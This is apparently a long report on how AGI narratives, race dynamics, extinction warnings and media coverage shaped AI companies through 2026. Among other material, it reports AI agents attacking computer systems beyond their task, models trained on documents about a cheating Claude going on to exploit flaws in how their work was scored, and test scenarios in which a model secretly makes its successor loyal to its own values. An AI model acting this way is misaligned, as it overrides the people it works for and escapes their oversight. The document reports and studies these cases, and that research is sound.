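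One technique is to deny being a prophet before making prophecies. Amodei says he had avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because he dislikes leaders who talk about the world after AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts an end to most cancers, a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy that he calls "eternal 1991". Barkett argues that this differs from ordinary hedging because the disclaimer doesn't narrow the predictions. Amodei could answer that he objected to leaders casting themselves as saviours, not to expecting great things. Barkett's parallel with Altman is weak, because the only example from Altman's essay is a sentence admitting that AI carries risks, which is not the same as denying that one is a prophet.

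Both essays also make AGI look like the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and adds that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone decides to walk along it, so the metaphor hides the choices that companies and investors are making. However, Altman's mention of "human will" suggests that the outcome isn't settled. Amodei's version is a hedged claim about democracy. He thinks humanity was already heading for democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could speed this up.

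Altman mentions risk and then turns to optimism. He writes that "it will not be an entirely positive story, but the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle the dangers. On lost jobs, he observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and a shortage of data, and then guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Barkett considers these numbers decoration because no model produced them. But a biologist who thinks clinical trials will be the bottleneck can at least dispute Amodei's list, whereas Altman's sentence contains no comparably specific claim.

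The last move is to make one's own company seem indispensable without praising it. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. He ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", where "we" could be humanity or the company. Barkett argues that a future which depends on powerful AI also depends on whoever builds it, so the company does not need to advertise. But Amodei could hardly have avoided this criticism, since praising Anthropic would have been self-promotion and barely mentioning it also counts against him. Barkett is more convincing in observing that the essays never raise some alternatives, such as a slower pace or other institutions in charge. This worries Barkett because companies, unlike governments, do not have to answer to voters for the visions of the future they set out.

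Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can show how a text works, but not whether anyone believed it or invested because of it. Barkett also claims that the resemblance between the two essays comes partly from the position the two companies occupy, because rivals with different attitudes to risk would otherwise try to sound different. Two essays are not enough to establish that. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the two men may have picked up the same way of talking. Vinge, who had no AI company to promote, also made the argument from inevitability in 1993, before either company existed.

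### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines why such promises survive for so long. It uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation at some undefined time in the future. Nobody can check these promises now, so they can keep attracting money. Ordinary hype surrounds a breakthrough or a product, and people can see whether it works once it arrives.

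The paper lists nine uncertainties that keep the promise of AGI open. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each lets a promoter adjust the promise without withdrawing it. In his essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. That would mean March 2030 if it takes 2,000 days, or mid-2038 if it takes 5,000.

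Predictions of when AGI will arrive are easier to check than predictions of the rewards it will bring. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI will begin to happen in 2030, and in 2011 Shane Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Hassabis also expects that if AGI solves the problems he has in mind, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", which no investor today will live long enough to check. Google owns DeepMind and makes large profits, so a need for outside capital can't fully explain why executives talk like this.

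Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible and that its promoters often have little tangible progress to show. These assumptions were doubtful in 2025 and are more doubtful after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Investors can also judge companies on more immediate results than the colonisation of the galaxy. They see revenue every quarter, and in November they gave OpenAI half of what it had asked for, though at a valuation 47% higher than in March.

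### A definition worth billions

Companies can keep the promise of AGI open more easily when nobody has to agree on what the term means. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", where both "highly" and "most" are open to dispute. This vagueness does little harm in a mission statement, but Microsoft's deal with OpenAI contained a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason never to agree that it had been achieved.

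According to documents reported by The Information, which Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this requirement as added to the usual test of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

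The contract's threshold for AGI is precise, but it measures profit rather than ability. A system that beat humans at every intellectual task would not count as AGI if competition kept its price, and so its profits, low. The threshold protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were due. Meanwhile, OpenAI could keep telling the public that AGI was close. The public and the investors understood "AGI" differently, and only the investors had seen the documents.

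From October 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder found this hard to reconcile with a statement that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems", since one point in a series is an odd basis for a contract term. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Greg Brockman came close to announcing AGI five months later, but by then his words do not seem to have put any of those payments at risk.

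The word "AGI" may still be worth money in OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Before the deal, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that part of Amazon's investment might depend on reaching AGI. That could be the milestone blacked out in the filings. GeekWire thinks it isn't, because Altman said that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". But a clause that releases $35 billion when AGI arrives would not stop the deal, so his remark doesn't settle whether the milestone is AGI. If it is, OpenAI has a reason to want a definition of AGI that is easy to meet.

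### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Promises of abundance are an obvious sales pitch. Many critics think warnings of extinction are one too, because a product powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds valuable. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the warnings "wishful worries", a borrowed term for imagined threats that distract from urgent ones, and argues that they let executives pose as guardians of humanity. Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers of AI in May 2023. Another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity and payment system for the age of AI, so he has a stake in both the problem and a proposed solution.

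Calling the warnings "marketing" can mean that they help to sell something, or that the people who give them don't believe them. One can be true without the other, since a sincere warning may be excellent advertising and an insincere one may put customers off. Marketing also can't explain where the warnings came from, because Good and Yudkowsky were giving them long before companies sold chatbots. Frightening stories also spread well without marketing. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, was already asking why pessimistic stories about AI had done so well in the competition for attention.

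There isn't enough evidence to show that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe help them raise money. Anthropic talks about catastrophe more than most companies, and in November 2026 Asianet Newsable reported that it expected to raise more than $80 billion by going public, at a valuation of at least $1.3 trillion. The warnings have not scared investors away, but that doesn't mean they attracted any, since a fast-growing business would appeal to investors anyway. OpenAI's announcement of its $122 billion round contains no warnings, although what it told investors in private may have been different. One of the firms that led the round was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen is unlikely to have been persuaded by warnings of extinction.

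The charge is more plausible when it concerns authority. People who seem to understand a danger best get invited to help write the rules, and a big company can afford to follow rules that would ruin a small one. Yet California's SB 53, one of the few laws to come out of these warnings so far, puts its main duties on the largest developers, which doesn't fit a plan to burden smaller rivals.

Amodei said he concentrated on risks partly because AI companies praising their own technology "can come off like propagandists". Critics now see the warnings as propaganda too. If they would also see silence about the risks as a cover-up, no statement by an AI company could count against their theory, and what the companies give up would be better evidence.

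OpenAI once agreed to terms that make sense if AGI is too important to belong to shareholders. It granted a licence that would end when AGI arrived, which made the licence worth less to the buyer, and its early investors accepted a cap on their profits. By 2026 OpenAI was no longer making deals that ended at AGI, as one would expect if the commitment had meant giving up little money while AGI seemed far away and more as the sums grew. But the licence clause was hardly a pure sacrifice, because it would have left OpenAI in sole possession of the most valuable technology in the world. A company could also agree to such terms because it expected AGI, without fearing extinction.

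A better sign of sincerity would be a company holding back a finished product because of a danger it had warned about, and losing sales to a competitor as a result. Calling a product "too dangerous to release" is also good publicity, so the lost sales would have to outweigh that benefit. Lobbying for a law that restricts the company more than its rivals would also be a sign of sincerity, but warning in general terms while opposing each specific bill would not.

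Private documents would be better evidence of what executives believe. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft revealed Microsoft's $92 billion target, and similar disclosures could show whether executives express the same fears to colleagues as they do to senators. Messages written before they had anything to sell would be the most useful. If executives joked about the warnings in private, that would show that those executives were insincere, but not that the researchers who work for them were.

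An experiment could partly answer whether warnings about extinction help AI companies raise money and win customers. Researchers could show investors or corporate customers the same pitch with and without a paragraph about extinction and compare how much they would pay. Once AI companies have publicly traded shares, economists could also study how share prices move when an executive gives a warning. They would have to exclude warnings that coincide with the release of a new model, because the price might rise in response to the model instead.

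## How belief in AGI helped start the race to build it

People who feared AGI founded or funded three of the companies now closest to building it. They usually reasoned that someone would build it anyway, so it should be someone they trusted.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. According to LittleSis, an online database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis met Peter Thiel, the company's first investor, at Yudkowsky's annual AI conference, which Thiel funded.

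Jaan Tallinn mattered less to DeepMind's funding than people tend to assume. Under a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a commenter who is evidently Tallinn wrote that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Elon Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than earn a return.

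After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, some people who already feared AGI began to fear Google in particular. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). The longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the best 50 or so researchers on start-up-like pay, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. OpenAI launched that December.

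Altman wrote this before OpenAI had anything to sell, so it is better evidence of what he believed than a speech to the Senate. But he was writing to Musk, a rich man who had publicly compared AI to summoning a demon, and court exhibits indexed by Tech Emails show Altman asking him for $20 million a year nine months later. Also, even if nobody can stop AGI from being built, it doesn't follow that a new competitor would build it more safely than Google.

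OpenAI's founders often feared that a particular person would control AGI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk as writing of DeepMind that "if they win, it will be really bad news", because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis of DeepMind creating an "AGI dictatorship". They then objected to a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

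The founders still dispute one another's motives. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for breach of contract, among other things, and asked the court to stop it from enriching Microsoft and Altman. OpenAI replied by publishing a November 2015 email in which Musk questioned the non-profit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside. In another email OpenAI released, quoted in Fortune (2024), he argued that only Tesla, his car company, gave OpenAI any hope of being "a counterweight to Google". Altman attributed the lawsuit to competition, telling a conference that "he's a competitor and we're doing well", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The two sides disagree about money and control, but neither denies that they set out to beat Google.

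OpenAI's 2018 charter showed some concern about racing and promised that if another safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. Three years later several of its senior researchers, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic as a competitor. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied the common explanation that they had objected to Microsoft's money, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said they had disagreed over how to do such things, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision.

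Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the positive case for founding Anthropic, which is that a careful company could make the whole industry safer. Rivals would adopt its published safety methods and copy the practices that attracted good staff, a process he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the gain in safety doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence if even the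 best practices are inadequate.

### Racing to the precipice

In 2013, before OpenAI existed, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how a race can make careful people reckless. A journal published their paper, "Racing to the Precipice", in 2016. "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021) restates the model and extends it.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. If a disaster happens, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the winner. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

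Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.8, Team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety of 0.8, its score is 0. B can then win by choosing a safety just below 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to B, so B races and A has to become less careful.

If A chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead, its score is 0.2, and B has to go below 0.3 to win. Winning that way is worth slightly less than 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B no longer gains by overtaking. A safety level of 0.6 is therefore the highest A can choose without giving B a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

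| A's lead | Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the model, the danger comes from close competition between teams that dread each other's victory, even though nobody is stupid or wants a disaster. The OpenAI emails describe that dread fairly exactly. Someone who expects a rival to set up a dictatorship has an enmity close to 1 and will accept a large risk of disaster to prevent the dictatorship.

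Adding a team also raises the chance of disaster. Suppose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Each of *n* such teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises that chance by about one point, but makes disaster more likely if it wins. The two effects balance when safety is 1/*n*. Two teams therefore choose 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and three choose 0.33, which gives 67%.

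More surprisingly, knowledge has the same effect. If the two teams learn both teams' capabilities before choosing their levels of safety, the leader's lead averages a third, so its safety also averages a third and the chance of disaster is again 67%. Teams that discover they are nearly level have to cut almost all of their safety precautions.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the model leaves out their main argument. In the model, all teams fear disaster equally and competition determines how careful they are, so a company cannot be more conscientious than its rivals or shame them into improving. If Amodei is right about the race to the top, a third team could lower the risk, but the model can't be used to test whether he is right.

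The 2016 model also reduces the race to one decision and one catastrophe that harms everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, safe work is slower and more expensive, and a reckless team risks a setback that harms only itself. That describes a leaked database or a failed product better than an escaped superintelligence. The teams in the 2016 model can't sign a treaty either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries instead of companies and concludes that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

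Real people may not calculate like the teams in the 2016 model, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led human participants to develop AI less safely. In the 2016 model, the leading team also cuts corners, because the other team might overtake it.

### Talking a race into existence

The model assumes that teams already know they are racing. In their 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked how teams come to think so, and argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that believes a rival is rushing to build a decisive technology will hurry, treat safety rules as a handicap and suspect that cooperation means giving away its lead. The rival sees this and concludes that it is in a race too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended that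 researchers describe AI as a shared project whose benefits do not depend on who arrives first.

Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project fits in a way he may not have intended, because fear of a German bomb helped produce the American one. Émigré physicists urged the United States to study an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. Their fear was sincere and, given what they knew, reasonable. Germany never came close, and the Americans continued their work after Germany surrendered.

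*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that a country, usually the United States, should, out of national self-interest, race to AGI and try to slow down its competitors. One of the view's four assumptions is that somebody else is racing or soon will be. This assumption becomes more likely to be true when enough people in Washington and Beijing repeat it, unlike an assumption about how powerful AGI would be.

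Even calls for restraint can sound like race talk. When Amodei asked for a slowdown in 2026, he insisted that it must not let China overtake the United States and backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Chinese state media saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily called it a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware.

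Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an argument but did not measure the effect they described, and nobody knows how much of the competition between the two countries comes from talk. Both countries had ordinary commercial and military reasons to develop AI quickly. If a rival really is racing, keeping quiet about it will not make it stop. The argument is strongest where there is little evidence about the rival, because rhetoric can then most easily shape what people believe.

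### The 2026 calls to slow down

By 2026 people inside the companies were describing a situation much like the one in the model. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the American government to support a joint effort. Amodei signed it. Anthropic had called in June for developers to slow down or stop, and Altman said in late July that they might have to slow down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

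Amodei's widely noticed call to slow AI development came on 12 September, three days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He had seen no point in a pause in 2023, when studying the models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

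He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then negotiate with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

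Their endorsements differed. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Hassabis said the direction was right but the "details need working through". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have prevented the incident that alarmed Amodei, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing and had not been released.

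So the companies agreed on inspection but not on how fast to develop AI. One obstacle was legal. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of conspiring to give customers slower progress, as The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. Their lawyer, who shares the fear behind the slowdown, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between companies govern its safety.

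Lack of trust was another obstacle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the man calling for a slower race was winning it, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A leader can gain from a rule that preserves the current ranking, which gives competitors a reason to resist it. That doesn't make the rule bad, since in the model a secure leader is also more careful.

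At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

By mid-October Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, desks, company hardware and access to many internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Mowshowitz considers this access useful but less than the "employee-like" access that Amodei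 had promised.

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, which began as a separate project, came out on 5 November. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). More computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and METR attributed most of it to AI helping with the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This confirms Amodei's first reason for worrying. Most of the period fell before he gave his word, so the finding doesn't show that he broke it, though Anthropic did finish training at least one more unreleased model in September or October. The company redacted the details of what was driving the speed-up. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*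 (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

Later that month Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first.

### Training models on stories about AI

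Language models learn from text, and a good deal of that text describes machines that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns to behave like those machines, the extinction narrative could be a performative prediction, one that helps bring about what it predicts, even if it persuades no humans.

Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this in January 2025. They further trained models on invented documents that said either that Claude often cheats by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, or that it never cheats. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. Models that were trained on the documents about a cheating Claude became more likely to cheat, but ordinary safety training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour.

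In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the training data from the start. They trained four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the documents. The other two versions were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AIs facing difficult choices behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

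The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team held back another 1,503 to test whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

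| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. Extra stories of misbehaviour raised misaligned choices by six points in the situations they covered and had no effect in others. Removing AI text helped more, but the filter removed films, news and safety research together, so it is unclear which of them did the harm. These findings offer some reassurance to writers who worry that each essay on AI takeover makes a takeover more likely, and to people who would rather add hopeful stories than censor gloomy ones.

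The advantage lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model initially trained on ordinary text. The model initially trained on extra stories of misbehaviour ended up slightly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour a model already recognises. But some of the harm persisted when the team added the bad stories only near the end of the initial training.

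Random guessing would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect models that barely understood the questions. The good examples were also close to coaching, with about 2,800 documents for every question they covered, although the result on the held-back questions shows that the models learned something more general. Choosing between two sentences is very different from acting over hours with real tools, and the team did not test the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. They trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the six-point difference.

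## How the news media carry warnings to the public

Few people read LessWrong or the essays of AI executives. Most learn about the dangers of AI from journalists, who decide which warnings to report and whom to ask about them. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a dissertation on extinction risk in the British press, distinguishes two effects of these decisions. Heavy coverage makes people think a subject is important, an effect called agenda-setting. Stressing some sides of the subject and neglecting others, called framing, affects what people think the problem is.

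### What researchers have counted

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed earlier research and found that most studies described news coverage of AI as positive overall but becoming slightly more negative. Most of those studies predate ChatGPT, and several of the largest rely mainly on the New York Times.

One study covers the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Its researchers searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, and retrieved 15,539 articles. Removing duplicates and articles that didn't discuss AI left 5,846, with about 49,000 relevant sentences.

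A program then labelled each sentence with "semantic frames", types of situation with roles for the participants. For example, in a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images, the word "warning" signals a Warning frame, and the artists are its speakers. Counting frames before and after the launch shows who is speaking and what AI is said to be doing, whereas older methods mostly measured whether the words were pleasant.

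News coverage of AI grew tenfold after ChatGPT's launch. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and writers linked AI with danger more often. The growth may be inflated, because the researchers found their articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages. A bigger problem is that the six months after the launch also included an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Reporters may have written more about danger because of the chatbot, or because campaigners had given them warnings to report. The study cannot separate these explanations, and Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that it can. They also count much besides extinction as "danger".

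Extinction was a small part of news coverage of AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed coverage in 27 countries and found that existential risks came fifth of six groups, behind societal risks, legal risks, cognitive risks and unsafe content, and ahead of environmental risks. The sample has no Latin American coverage, and all of it predates the events of 2026. Counting risks also doesn't measure their prominence, because one alarming front page may reach more people than 50 articles about privacy.

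Reporters covering AI have long relied on a small group of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study of 30 years of British and American news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Women made up 6% of the experts, and journalists preferred people from industry to people from universities. The reporters are a small group too. Another study covered 3,098 articles published by four outlets over 11 years, and one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them. Anyone who wants to get a warning into the news therefore has to convince fairly few people.

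Felix Simon, who studies journalism at Oxford, describes AI coverage as a cycle in which a new technology raises wild expectations, reporters present it as utopian or dystopian, and more careful work appears months later. He said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism in North Carolina, said in the same article that reporters rarely go back to check whether a product worked because they have already moved on to the next one.

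Some stories don't fit Simon's two categories. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a study of AI news that proposed four narratives: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate harms to society and a balance of risks.

### Warnings made for headlines

In March 2023, just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. No leading laboratory did, but the letter was easy to report because it made one clear demand and its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter also covered propaganda and lost jobs, so reporters could choose which danger to lead with. It cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who objected that the letter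 put hypothetical future minds ahead of people whom companies were already harming.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that left out almost everything a signatory could object to, including any date, probability or policy. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) reprints the statement, which calls reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had not signed the pause letter, but they could sign this statement without promising to do anything. The Center said it wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Lennard objects that being listed beside pandemics and nuclear war is not very reassuring, because governments have done pitifully little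 about either.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, gives journalists a plot. Month by month, a fictional company automates its own research, and then the story splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, and people become very rich under a small committee that controls the machines. The New York Times covered it the day it came out. The title was memorable but a liability, because Kokotajlo's own median estimate for AGI was 2028 and his colleagues' were later.

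Yudkowsky and Soares put their whole claim in the title of their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the book and *AI 2027* revived the old case made by Good and Bostrom, and that this case distracts the public from the concentration of wealth and computing power in a few companies. It is largely true that they revived the old case, but that doesn't show the case was wrong. The complaint about distraction is a familiar one, and the evidence for it is weak.

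The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) presents both the utopian and the extinction narratives. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and asks pessimists, enthusiasts and the heads of AI companies what sort of world his child will live in. He invented the word "apocaloptimist" for someone who takes both narratives seriously.

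*Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (L.A. Times, 2026) says Yudkowsky tried for years, with little luck, to convey the urgency of the danger from AI. He proposed the name "Coxon Day" for 8 September 2026, the day somebody else succeeded.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He had used X only since January and was almost unknown there.

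Jacob Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*, he wrote his announcement in advance, revised it several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, hoping it would go "a bit viral". He also gave an exclusive interview to the Wall Street Journal, whose story appeared 18 minutes before his posts, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

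#### 8 September

Coxon posted seven messages shortly after 5 p.m. California time. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and both were "gambling with our lives". RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) reprinted most of the rest. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He also said that the people building them "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press admitted their fear in private.

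Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI, one of his two employers, had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, the other, had grasped it, but they thought they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

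Kokotajlo shared the thread with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. Two other campaigners, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, reposted it within 15 minutes, according to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026).

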